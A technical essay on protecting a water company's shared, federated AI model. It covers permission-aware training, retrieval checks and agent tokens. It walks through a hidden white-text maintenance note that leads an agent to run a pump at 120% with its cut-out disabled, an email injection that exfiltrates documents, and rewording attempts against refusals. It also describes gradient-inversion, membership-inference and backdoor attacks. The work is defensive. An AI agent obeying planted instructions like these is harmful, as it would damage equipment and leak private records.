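A database can show a contractor the rows for station 412 and withhold those for station 77. A model trained on both stations' records can't do this in the same way. The argument has five premises:

1. Ordinary access control attaches a permission to an item and withholds the item from anyone who lacks that permission.
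2. Training on a record changes parameters that the model also uses for other things, and no particular parameter holds that record.
3. The model may use any of those parameters in answering any question.
4. An answer carries no label showing which training records influenced it.
5. Models sometimes disclose what they learned in training, either word for word or in paraphrase.

Anyone allowed to query the model may therefore learn something from any record in its training data, and checks on individual records cannot prevent this once training is over.

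The second premise is the easiest to dispute, since developers can keep some knowledge in separate parameters. But *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that cleanly separating restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities is nearly impossible without degrading the model. The fifth premise is a matter of degree. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that memorisation grows with model size and training set size. They add that a model can leak an internal policy without having memorised a sentence of it. Similarly, a rival of the contractor at station 77 wouldn't need the exact fault log, because learning that "pumps of that make on the northern line rarely last 14 months" would be useful enough before the next bid.

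Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, accept the conclusion and build a rule on it: an organisation may give a user a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document used to fine-tune it. If $A(d)$ is the set of people allowed to read document $d$, and $D$ is the training set, the permitted users are

$$U(D) = \bigcap_{d \in D} A(d).$$

Each document added to $D$ can shrink this group but never enlarge it.

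Suppose each of four contractors has 2,000 private fault records that only it and the water company may read, and all five organisations may read another 600. Only the water company may use a model trained on all 8,600 records. A model for the company and one contractor can be trained on 2,600 records, and a model for all five organisations can be trained on only the 600 shared records, about 7% of the total.

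Bhatt and colleagues treat the choice as a graph problem. They draw a line between each document and each person or group allowed to read it, and look for a biclique, which is a set of documents and a set of readers with every possible line between them. Any biclique gives a safe pairing of training data and users. If an administrator has no preference, the researchers look for the biclique with the most lines. Here that would be the company-only model, which no contractor may use. It has 8,600 lines, compared with 5,200 for a model shared with one contractor and 3,000 for the one shared by all. Their faster heuristic, which starts from existing access lists, would choose the model shared with one contractor. The water company should instead use their simpler method, which is to name the users first and then collect every document that all of them may read. Microsoft has put an initial version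 of this approach into Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data.

The rule is provably safe if the access lists are correct, but it conflicts with the reason contractors share a model, which is to learn from faults they haven't seen themselves. A contractor may be happy for rivals to learn that a certain bearing fails in hard water, but not how often its own bearings fail. The rule can't distinguish the two, because it treats any influence on the model as access to the record.

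One option is to record permission for the shared model to learn from each document separately from permission to read it. A contractor could allow learning from records of common faults and refuse it for anything that reveals costs or failure rates. By allowing it, the contractor would accept a risk of disclosure, and should know how large that risk is. The company therefore still needs ways to reduce the risk.

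### Remedies inside and around the model

The company could train a separate adapter for each contractor on that contractor's records and keep the base model free of private data. When a query arrives, the server loads the adapter that matches the authenticated sender. This check is as strong as an ordinary database permission because the running model contains nothing learned from other contractors' records. The drawback is that a contractor with 20 stations gets an adapter trained on very few failures.

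Sharing between some contractors but not others can quickly increase the number of adapters needed. Ten contractors can form 1,023 different groups, and each might need its own adapter. *Permit* (2026), which proposes graded permissions within a model, describes such approaches as difficult to scale to fine-grained or hierarchical permissions. The paper on activation-space control similarly criticizes the work needed whenever permissions change.

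Merging ready-made adapters would avoid training one for every group. *PermDoRA* (2026) trains an adapter for each subject area, splits each one into directions and magnitudes, and averages the directions subject to a role-based policy. It studies how adapters interfere with one another, which is a reason to test any merged adapter before relying on it. Merging also brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because once the company has merged the adapters of contractors A and B, it can't withhold A's part from B.

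**Permission checks before retrieval.** In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a document store and adds the relevant passages to the model's question. The documents stay in a database, so the company can still block access to each one individually. Many systems fetch the best-matching passages and then remove the forbidden ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, cites a test by Namboothiri in which this order exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. By the time the filter runs, the text has left the database, and any program that handled it could have copied it.

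The alternative is to check permissions during the search, so that the database never returns a forbidden row. The same survey reports that Budigi and Sirigiri used this method to cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of only two leaks, and a run of 1,000 queries without a leak is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The result also can't be compared directly with the 86.1%, which comes from a different system. A better reason to check permissions early is that text the database never returns can't leak at a later stage. This method does require accurate labels on the documents. If a clerk files station 77's log under station 412, the permission check will pass and the contractor will read the wrong log.

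Linked records need an authorisation check at every link. For example, a fault record at station 412 might point to a pump model, which points to a technician's report from station 77. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence, Retrieval Pivot, that checks authorisation at each link. According to the survey, controls of this kind commonly reduce speed, retrieval quality or usefulness.

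Access checks should cover everyone who will receive a model's answer, as well as the person who asks for it. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob sends Alice an email containing hidden instructions. When Alice uses an AI assistant to answer it, the assistant retrieves documents that she may read and Bob may not, and puts their contents into the reply in a code she doesn't notice. They report that such attacks can succeed even when people review both the email and the reply. Their remedy is to retrieve only what everyone in the exchange may read. If the water company's model drafts a report for a contractor, it should therefore search with the contractor's permissions, even when a company engineer starts the search.

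Retrieval is better suited to providing facts about particular stations than to improving a model's diagnostic skill. Bhatt and colleagues consider fine-tuning more effective for giving a model specialist knowledge, with retrieval as a complement. It would be reasonable to train the adapter on fault patterns the contractors have agreed to share and keep names, dates, costs and failure counts in the database.

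**Models trained to follow permissions.** A developer can also tell the model who is asking and train it to refuse requests for information that person isn't allowed to see. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tests this with models that write database queries, where a program can check exactly whether each answer obeyed the policy. It compares a plain instruction in the prompt, a separate permission check before the answer, and fine-tuning with LoRA. The paper measures both leaks and wrongful refusals, because a model that refuses more often leaks less but also refuses more legitimate questions. It also warns that models may seem to follow permissions in simple tests but fail on real data or detailed policies.

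Newer methods work on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a question. The activation-space paper found that questions under different permissions form separable clusters in the model's middle layers, and uses these clusters to control what the model may answer. *Permit* also intervenes on activations, because real organisations have several grades of permission, which a choice between answering and refusing doesn't fit. The clusters are useful evidence that a model can represent what kind of question it has received. But attackers will look for unusual wording that lands in the wrong cluster, and good separation on ordinary questions doesn't rule out that such wording exists.

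If a model refuses 99% of forbidden questions and its failures are independent, someone who tries 200 wordings of a forbidden question will get at least one answer with probability $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Repeating a request doesn't improve the chance of getting past a database permission.

**Output filters.** A filter checks each answer before it leaves the server. It can reliably catch a password, or a rival's name if the company has listed it. Bhatt and colleagues object that a filter can't detect whether an answer came from training data that the user isn't allowed to see. For example, a remark about pumps on the northern line would pass if it contained no names or forbidden words.

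A more serious weakness of filters and trained refusals at the water company is that they constrain only people who query the server. The gateways used for training already hold the base model and the adapter, so a contractor can run those copies without a filter or fine-tune them until they stop refusing. Only the choice of training data and the separation of adapters protect a record from someone who has the weights. The company should make those two decisions first and treat refusals and filters as extra protection against people who can only query the model.

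### When the model can act

So far the model has only given advice. The company might also use it as an agent, a program that chooses and uses tools to pursue a task. Some of these tools may change the speed of a pump. The agent then needs its own permissions. Giving it an engineer's password is the quickest way to set it up, but the agent could then do everything the engineer may do, and its actions would look the same as the engineer's in the log. NIST advises giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

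Delegated authority means that the engineer lends the agent part of their permissions for a task. The usual tool is OAuth, a standard by which a server issues tokens, small signed records that state what their holder may do. Suppose the duty engineer asks an agent to review last night's maintenance notes at station 412:

1. The engineer logs on and describes the task.
2. An authorisation server checks what the engineer may do and what the company permits this agent to do.
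3. It issues a token that names the agent, the engineer and station 412. The token permits the agent to read notes and vibration data there, and expires after ten minutes.
4. The agent presents the token with each request, and the enforcement point at the station compares the request with what the token permits.

A plain token works for whoever holds it, so a thief who finds one in a log file can use it until it expires. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a key pair. The agent must sign each request with its private key, so the token is useless on its own. If the agent passes part of the task to a second agent, the second agent's token should permit no more than the first's. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which is intended to keep permissions narrowing in this way along a chain of people and agents. NIST (2026)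 published its final guidelines on protecting tokens in September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how organisations issue, verify and revoke tokens.

### The maintenance note and the confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with few rights manipulates into misusing its own broad rights. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the company's billing file, which the compiler then overwrote. Amazon Web Services lists confused deputies among the older risks that apply directly to AI agents.

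At the water company, the attack could go like this:

1. A contractor's technician may write maintenance notes at station 412 but may not control its pumps. The technician writes "Bearing greased, no further action" and adds, in white text on a white background, that the service procedure now requires the pump to run at 120% speed with the vibration cut-out disabled.
2. The duty engineer asks the agent to go through the notes and deal with anything routine.
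3. The agent reads the note. The engineer's request and the technician's text both reach the language model as text, and the model may treat the hidden sentence as part of its task.
4. The agent sends the command to the pump controller. Its certificate is valid, its software matches the approved version, and its token covers pump settings because routine work sometimes requires them.

Every check passes, and the technician has controlled a pump without permission. Proof of possession doesn't help, because the real agent signed the command.

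The narrow token from the previous example would have stopped the attack, since it permitted only reading. Many tasks do need some power to act, however, and Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. A common rule limits the agent to

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{requester}} \cap P_{\text{task}},$$

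the permissions that the agent, the person who made the request and the task have in common. This protects against a technician who gives the agent an order directly. It doesn't protect against the note, because the person who made the request is the engineer, who may change pump speeds.

The company therefore has to track who wrote the text the agent reads. Booth and colleagues propose recording where prompts and input data come from and considering this when deciding what an agent may do. In a strict version, an agent that has read a technician's note is limited to that technician's permissions until the task ends. This blocks the hidden command, but it also blocks an honest request in a note to slow down a worn pump. A more flexible version has the agent write its plan before it opens any notes. The plan might be "read the notes, then reduce speed by up to 10% where vibration is high".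 Any action outside the plan, such as setting the speed to 120%, would need new approval.

Asking the engineer to approve every action is a weak substitute. NIST compares it to attacks in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim finally presses "allow". An engineer who approves 80 harmless adjustments in a shift may well approve the 81st without reading it. The company should save approval requests for rare and dangerous actions, and show the engineer the exact command and the note that led to it.

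The last limit should be in the pump controller. If the controller rejects speeds above 100% and has no command for disabling the vibration cut-out, a deceived agent can waste electricity or stop a pump but can't easily wreck it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South treats access management as a safety system for agents that control physical equipment. That is sensible, but it shouldn't be the only safety system, because an access rule depends on someone having foreseen the request.

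### NIST's work on agents

NIST has not yet issued a standard or practice guide for agent identity and authorisation. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published the draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. Its questions include how to apply zero trust to agents, handle delegation, and limit the damage after hidden instructions have taken effect. The Center is considering building on existing standards such as OAuth. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

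The centre has since released a summary of the comments and begun a series of posts. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and describes the project as potential.

The proposed project would cover only part of the water company's problem. Booth and colleagues plan to focus on agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which may rule out a contractor's agent. They also exclude systems that only retrieve documents and models that use only their training data, so the project wouldn't address what a contractor can learn by querying the shared model.

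## Keeping updates secret

Access rules can stop one contractor from reading another's updates, but in basic federated averaging the cloud provider that runs the aggregator receives every update in readable form. The fault records never leave the stations, but under some conditions the provider can reconstruct them from the updates almost word for word.

### How an update reveals a record

Take a single neuron in a network, which computes $y = w \cdot x + b$ from an input $x$ and passes the result on if it is positive. Training works out the gradient, which is how the error $L$ would change with each parameter. For a neuron that the input has activated, the chain rule gives

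$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\, x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{\partial L / \partial w}{\partial L / \partial b}.$$

If the bias has a gradient of 0.2 and the two weights have gradients of 0.6 and 1.0, dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the input, (3, 5). After one simple training step, a gateway's update is the gradient times a constant, which cancels in the division. With several records in a batch, the division gives a mixture of their inputs, and the attacker has to separate them.

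Gradient inversion recovers training data from gradients or updates. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues did it for images by starting from random inputs and adjusting them until their gradient matched the one the server had received. Text is harder to recover because it consists of tokens, which can't change by small amounts.

*DAGER* (2024) made it possible to recover the exact text of whole batches. A layer's gradient matrix is built from the embeddings of the training tokens, the lists of numbers that represent those tokens inside the model. If there are few tokens, the columns of the matrix span only a small subspace. The attacker tests every token in the vocabulary at every position, keeps those whose embeddings lie in the subspace, and assembles them into sentences. With LoRA, this works only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank. A single 40-token fault record exceeds this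 limit for a rank-8 adapter, so adapters seemed to offer some protection.

### Newer attacks on language models

Four attacks published in 2026 get around different limits of DAGER. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates candidate sentences, computes the gradient each would produce, and picks the few whose gradients best add up to the observed one. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's yes-or-no test for each token with a gradual search for embeddings close to the subspace, which tolerates noise better.

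The other two target small trainable modules. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks bottleneck adapters, which pass data through a narrow layer. Unlike LoRA, these adapters have biases and activation functions, so the division above applies to them. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) attacks LoRA by having a malicious server alter the base model before the devices download it. The altered model makes one chosen token dominate each column of the gradient of $B$. One layer's matrix can then expose at most $r$ tokens, so the server spreads its targets over several layers. At rank $r = 4$, four layers expose a 16-token sentence.

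The table gives their results. ROUGE scores measure the overlap between recovered and original text, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Attack | What the devices train | Server | Success | Where it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | Full model, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters | Follows the protocol | ROUGE-L of 76 for batches of 16 long film reviews | Quality falls in larger batches, but some text is still recoverable at 128 |
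| Kalikman and colleagues | Full model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters | Follows the protocol | ROUGE-1 of 92 for batches of 8 passages of 16 tokens | 19 after adding noise |
| Chen and colleagues | Bottleneck adapters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters | Follows the protocol | ROUGE-1 of 100 for batches of 128 | 0 for batches of 64 on GPT-2 Large, on two of three datasets |
| Sami and colleagues | LoRA of rank 4, RoBERTa-base | Alters the model | 98% or more of tokens for batches of 8 | 42–52% for batches of 64 |

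Chen and colleagues prove that their attack cannot recover more distinct tokens than the bottleneck has neurons. Their main tests used a bottleneck half as wide as the model, and narrower ones leaked less. GPT-2's bottleneck, which is narrower than Qwen's, is a better explanation for the failures at 64 than the one they suggest. They think GPT-2's attention, which uses only earlier tokens, may be the cause, but Qwen's attention works the same way.

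The attack on LoRA is not designed to keep the model accurate. A gateway could block it by comparing the base model's hash with the one its supplier published, if the supplier is honest. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that malicious servers are no serious threat to practical systems, because devices can run statistical checks on a model's parameters before training. That may be true for known attacks, but a server can test a new attack against the same checks before using it.

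Most of these experiments assume that a device takes one training step before uploading the result. In federated averaging, it takes many steps and the server sees only the starting and final parameters, which offers some protection. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) reduces this protection for images by estimating the gradients along the path between those parameters. Li and Li also recovered substantial text after several passes over the local data. However, *CENSOR* (2025) tested five attacks on images and found that they were a threat mostly in the first few passes of training, even with one image per batch.

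The water company's risk depends on how its gateways train. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reconstructs images from LoRA updates for batches of 4 and 16, but at rank 128 and after a single training step. None of these attacks has been shown to let an honest server recover 500 fault records from a rank-8 adapter after many steps. The provider can still store today's updates and attack them later with better methods, so the company shouldn't rely on the attacks staying this weak.

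### Membership inference

Sometimes the attacker only wants to confirm a guess. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. The method of Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, needs the gradients from only one round:

1. The server runs the suspected record $x$ through the model and notes its embedding $f(x)$ where it enters the trained layer.
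2. It finds the closest point to $f(x)$ in the subspace $S$ that the device's gradients span. Call this point $P_S f(x)$.
3. It measures the remaining distance, $r = \lVert f(x) - P_S f(x) \rVert_1$, and concludes that the device trained on the record if $r$ is below a threshold.

The accuracy was close to 100% in most tests on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method applies to both LoRA and bottleneck adapters, but it also assumes one training step per upload.

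Confirming guesses works especially well on records that follow a template. If the provider knows that contractors write "Bearing replaced at station 77 on" followed by a date, it can try all 365 dates in a year and learn when the bearing failed. Even a small error rate matters in such a search, because a test that wrongly accepts 1% of false records would also return three or four wrong dates.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

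The aggregator needs only the sum of the updates, which reveals less than the individual updates do. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard. Some parameters of a typical model change only if the user has typed a particular word, so one phone's update can reveal its owner's vocabulary. The sum shows that somebody typed the word, but not who.

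Secure aggregation produces the sum without revealing the individual updates. In the version by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, the devices have a fixed order, and each pair $u < v$ agrees on a random mask $s_{u,v}$. Device $u$ adds the mask to its update and device $v$ subtracts it. Device $u$ therefore sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R .$$

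When the aggregator adds all the messages, each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel, leaving $\sum_u y_u = \sum_u x_u \pmod R$.

Suppose three gateways have the values 3, 5 and 4. Gateways 1 and 2 share the mask 7, gateways 1 and 3 share 2, and gateways 2 and 3 share 9.

| Gateway | Value | Calculation | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 + 7 + 2 | 12 |
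| 2 | 5 | 5 − 7 + 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 − 2 − 9 | −7 |
| Sum | 12 | | 12 |

The table leaves out the "mod $R$", which makes numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. If $R$ is 100, gateway 3 sends 93 instead of −7, and the total of 112 wraps around to 12. When each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, each message is too, whatever the update, so one message alone reveals nothing about the update.

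Real updates contain fractions, so the gateways first scale and round them to integers. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), for instance, describes a system for brain recordings that does integer arithmetic modulo $2^{32}$. To get the weighted average, each gateway multiplies its update by its number of records and sends the record count as an additional masked value. The aggregator then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of records.

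An adapter with a million parameters needs a million random numbers for every pair of gateways. To avoid sending them all, each pair agrees on a short seed, and both gateways expand it with the same pseudorandom generator. They agree on the seed using Diffie–Hellman, in which each gateway combines its own private key with the other's public key. The server can relay the public keys, so the gateways don't need a direct connection. As with TLS, the key exchange should be post-quantum, because the provider could store the messages and work out the seeds later with a quantum computer.

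### When a gateway drops out

Suppose gateway 3 loses its link before sending anything. The aggregator has 12 + 7 = 19, but the two remaining values add up to 8. The extra 11 is the sum of the masks 2 and 9, which gateway 3 should have cancelled.

To prepare for dropouts, each gateway splits its private key into shares and gives one, encrypted, to every other gateway. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. Shamir's secret sharing does this by hiding the secret in a random curve and using points on the curve as shares. With $t = 2$, the curve is a straight line, so two points are needed to determine it. After gateway 3 drops out, the aggregator collects $t$ shares of that gateway's key, rebuilds the key, computes the masks 2 and 9, and subtracts them.

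This creates a new problem if gateway 3 was only slow. Its message of −7 arrives a minute later, and the aggregator, which now knows both masks, computes gateway 3's private value, −7 + 2 + 9 = 4. To prevent this, every gateway also adds a private random mask that no other gateway knows, and distributes shares of this mask as well. If gateway 3's private mask is 6, it sends −1, and the aggregator can compute only −1 + 2 + 9 = 10. For each gateway, the others release shares of its key if it dropped out or shares of its private mask if its message arrived, but never both.

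A dishonest server could tell some gateways that gateway 3 had dropped out and others that it hadn't. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore raise $t$ from just over half of the participants to two thirds, or to four fifths if the server can also read some participants' memory. If 130 of the water company's gateways exchange shares, the thresholds are 87 and 104. The company's usual 100 replies would meet the lower threshold, but the round would fail under the higher one. The 2017 protocol also has the surviving gateways sign the list of survivors, which helps them notice if the server shows them different lists.

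### What the masks cost

Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit values each, a device transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. For 130 gateways and a million-parameter adapter, their 2016 formula gives about 1.5 times as much, or 3 megabytes instead of 2. Nearly all the increase comes from the larger range of the sum, since the total of 130 16-bit numbers can need 24 bits. The extra megabyte is tolerable even on a poor mobile link, although the additional exchanges create more opportunities for the link to fail.

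Each gateway must also expand each of 129 seeds into a million numbers. The construction in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* greatly reduces how fast this work grows with the number of participants. Dropouts create a lot of work for the server. If 30 of the 130 gateways fail after sharing their keys, the server must regenerate the 3,000 masks between them and the 100 remaining gateways, each a million numbers long. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this step as a major bottleneck, and *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) shows running times rising rapidly with the dropout rate.

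### A server that picks the participants

Summing updates protects each one only if the server doesn't know the rest of the sum. Suppose the provider invites 129 fake gateways that it controls, along with station 412. It can then subtract the fake gateways' updates from the sum to get station 412's update. *NET-SA* (2025) states that at least two participants must be honest, and even then the server learns the sum of their two updates.

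Bonawitz and colleagues require a public register of keys that each device can check, to stop a server from adding fake participants. The water company's register of stations could serve this purpose if contractors can inspect it. Each gateway must also check the other participants' certificates itself instead of trusting the server.

A register doesn't help if the server chooses only registered devices that it has already corrupted, a possibility that *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) warns of. The framework in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) draws participants using a public source of randomness rather than letting the server choose them. If 50 of the company's 1,000 gateways are corrupt, a random group of 130 will contain only six or seven of them on average.

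The server can also isolate one update when every participant is genuine. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes an attack in which the server sends its target the real model and sends everyone else a different model, chosen so that their updates carry no information. The sum then exposes the target's update, even though the masks work as designed.

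LoRA makes this attack very simple. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the product $BA$, the gradients of the two factors are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^{\top} G .$$

If a server sends an adapter with $A = B = 0$, both gradients are zero, so 129 honest gateways train on their records and send back updates of zero. Refusing all-zero adapters would help little, because tiny values would work almost as well. A better defence is for each gateway in a pair to mix a hash of the adapter it received into the seed for the pair's mask. If the two gateways have different adapters, their masks won't cancel, and the server gets a meaningless total.

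### Differential privacy

Even a correctly computed sum depends on every record in it. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) describes the attacker's task as telling apart two neighbouring datasets, which differ in at most one record, from the adapter update that one of them produced. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set of outcomes $S$,

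$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

$\delta$ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. If $\delta = 0$, an attacker who starts with even odds that a record is in the data can become at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ certain that it is. This bound is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ but 99.97% for $\varepsilon = 8$, so a formal guarantee can be very weak when $\varepsilon$ is large.

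To protect a gateway's whole contribution, the company would treat two datasets as neighbours if they differ only in one gateway's data. Each gateway shrinks any update longer than a limit $C$ to that length, so that no gateway can change the sum of the updates by more than a known amount. Random noise proportional to $C$ is then added.

With local noise, each gateway adds noise to its update before sending it, so it doesn't need to trust the aggregator. With central noise, the gateways must trust the aggregator to keep their individual updates private and to add noise once to the sum. If hiding one gateway takes noise with a standard deviation of $s$, central noise changes the average of 100 updates by about $s/100$. The combined local noise from 100 gateways has a standard deviation of $10s$, so it changes the average by about $s/10$, ten times as much.

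The company can combine the privacy of local noise with the accuracy of central noise. Each gateway adds noise of only $s/10$, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, in which the noise has built up to $s$. If 20 gateways collude with the server and leave out their noise, the total falls to about $0.89s$, so each gateway should add slightly more than $s/10$.

A test of noise as a defence can mislead if the noise is added too late. Chen and colleagues had the server add noise after combining the updates. Strong noise stopped the reconstruction, but their attacker is the server, which would already have seen the updates without noise. Kalikman and colleagues added noise before the server saw the gradient. At a standard deviation of 0.001, which had little effect on the model's accuracy, their attack still scored 71 on a single passage. They didn't limit the size of the gradients,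 so this noise gives no formal guarantee, but the result shows that noise weak enough to preserve accuracy may also give little protection.

Stronger privacy guarantees usually reduce accuracy. *SafeLM* (2026), a study of federated language models, reports 98.2% accuracy for ordinary federated averaging and 93.8% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. In the same comparison, secure aggregation reportedly stopped all recovery of labels but left the reconstruction of inputs unchanged. This is odd, so the comparison's figures are best treated as approximate.

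The loss of accuracy from differential privacy can be acceptable in production, as it is in Google's phone keyboard, Gboard. Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google had deployed more than twenty Gboard language models trained with differential privacy and would require it for future ones. Pretraining on public text helped keep the models useful. By the usual conversion, the guarantees correspond to values of $\varepsilon$ from about 4 to 16 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$, much weaker than in *SafeLM*. Google can also average updates from thousands of phones in a round. With 5,000 phones, the same central noise has one fiftieth of the effect that it has with 100 gateways, so the water company would have to accept less accuracy or less privacy than Google.

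### Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying the encryptions of 3, 5 and 4 gives an encryption of their sum, 12. The provider can therefore add up the updates without reading them. If it has no decryption key, it can also return the encrypted sum to the gateways without learning the sum.

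The difficulty is deciding who holds the key. If every gateway has it, a provider can decrypt all the updates it has received by stealing one gateway. Participants could instead generate and use the key jointly, but *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* describes this as too resource-intensive on a large scale.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from private inputs without showing them to each other. Secure aggregation with masks is one form of it. Another uses two servers under different owners. With numbers that wrap around at 100, the gateways could split their values like this:

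| Value | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 62 |
| 5 | 88 | 17 |
| 4 | 30 | 74 |
| Sum | 59 | 53 |

The two totals add up to 112, which wraps around to 12. Each server on its own sees only random numbers. If a gateway drops out, both servers leave out its shares, and nobody has to rebuild any masks.

The following comparison assumes a million-parameter adapter that takes up 2 megabytes without protection. For homomorphic encryption, it also assumes a 2,048-bit Paillier key and 85 values packed into each encrypted number.

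| Method | What it hides from the provider | Whom it relies on | Cost to a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks | Each update, but not the sum | Enough honest gateways in each round | About 3 MB, 129 masks to compute and several exchanges |
| Homomorphic encryption | Each update, and the sum if the provider has no key | Whoever holds the key | About 6 MB and 11,800 slow encryptions |
| Two-server computation | Each update, and the sum if the servers return their totals to the gateways | Two servers that don't collude | About 3 MB to one server and a short seed to the other |

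At an assumed 50 milliseconds per encryption, a gateway would spend about ten minutes on the Paillier version. Newer schemes are faster, but the question of who should hold the key remains. Li and colleagues list lightweight multi-party computation among the open problems for IoT devices. The two-server method requires little computation from the gateways, which only split their updates. In *DisAgg* (2026), a randomly chosen committee of devices adds the updates together. This avoids the need for another server operator but gives the gateways on the committee extra work.

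Two servers would suit the water company best, since its gateways often lose their connections. The company shouldn't run the second server, because it pays the provider and might persuade the provider to share data. An auditor chosen by the contractors would be better. A single aggregator in a TEE would be simpler, but someone with physical access to the machine might be able to read the updates.

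### What the sum and the finished model reveal

If 100 gateways each take one training step on one record, the sum of their updates is, apart from a constant factor, the gradient of a batch of 100 records. Li and Li recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. Secure aggregation may therefore hide which gateway a record came from but leave the record readable. The text itself reveals the source if it names a station or a type of pump that only one station has. When each gateway trains on hundreds of records over many steps, the sum mixes far more text than these attacks have handled.

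The finished adapter reveals information about its training data to anyone who holds it, however well the company encrypted the training. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) assembles fifteen membership inference attacks on fine-tuned language models, several of which compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. An attacker can check how well the model predicts a suspected fault record with and without the adapter. If the adapter improves the prediction much more for this record than for similar ones, the record was probably in the training data. Every gateway that trains has both the base model and the adapter, so a contractor can run this test on its rivals' records without contacting the server.

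Differential privacy limits this test because its guarantee also covers anything computed later from the protected updates. But the guarantee weakens when a secret involves many gateways. If each gateway gets $\varepsilon = 1$ over all of training, a contractor with 300 stations gets only $\varepsilon = 300$, which is worthless. A rival might be unable to tell whether station 77 contributed a particular record, yet still learn from the adapter how long the contractor's pumps usually last.

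## Checking updates for poisoning

A gateway that passes every check on its identity, software and permissions can still send an update that makes the shared model worse, as with the hijacked gateway and the heat lamp described earlier. A broken sensor can do similar harm by accident. The aggregator therefore has to check the contents of each update.

### Data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors

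In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training records and lets the normal program compute the update. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, which allows much more freedom. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no training record can produce any other value, but an attacker who writes the update can enter any number.

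Attestation is useful against poisoning even though it can't detect false records. A contractor whose gateway must prove that it runs the approved training program is limited to data poisoning, unless the contractor can exploit a bug in that program.

The attacker's aim matters as much as the method. Untargeted poisoning makes the model less accurate in general, while a backdoor changes its answers only when the input contains a trigger. For example, the pump model might diagnose every fault correctly until a log contains a certain job code, and then always recommend a new pump. Testing the model on old fault records wouldn't reveal this unless one of them contained the code. Triggers can also be long text templates, topics, or cues that carry over from one language to another, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

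### One attacker against an average

Suppose nine gateways send 1 for some parameter and the tenth sends −19. With equal weights, the mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 1 - 19}{10} = -1 .$$

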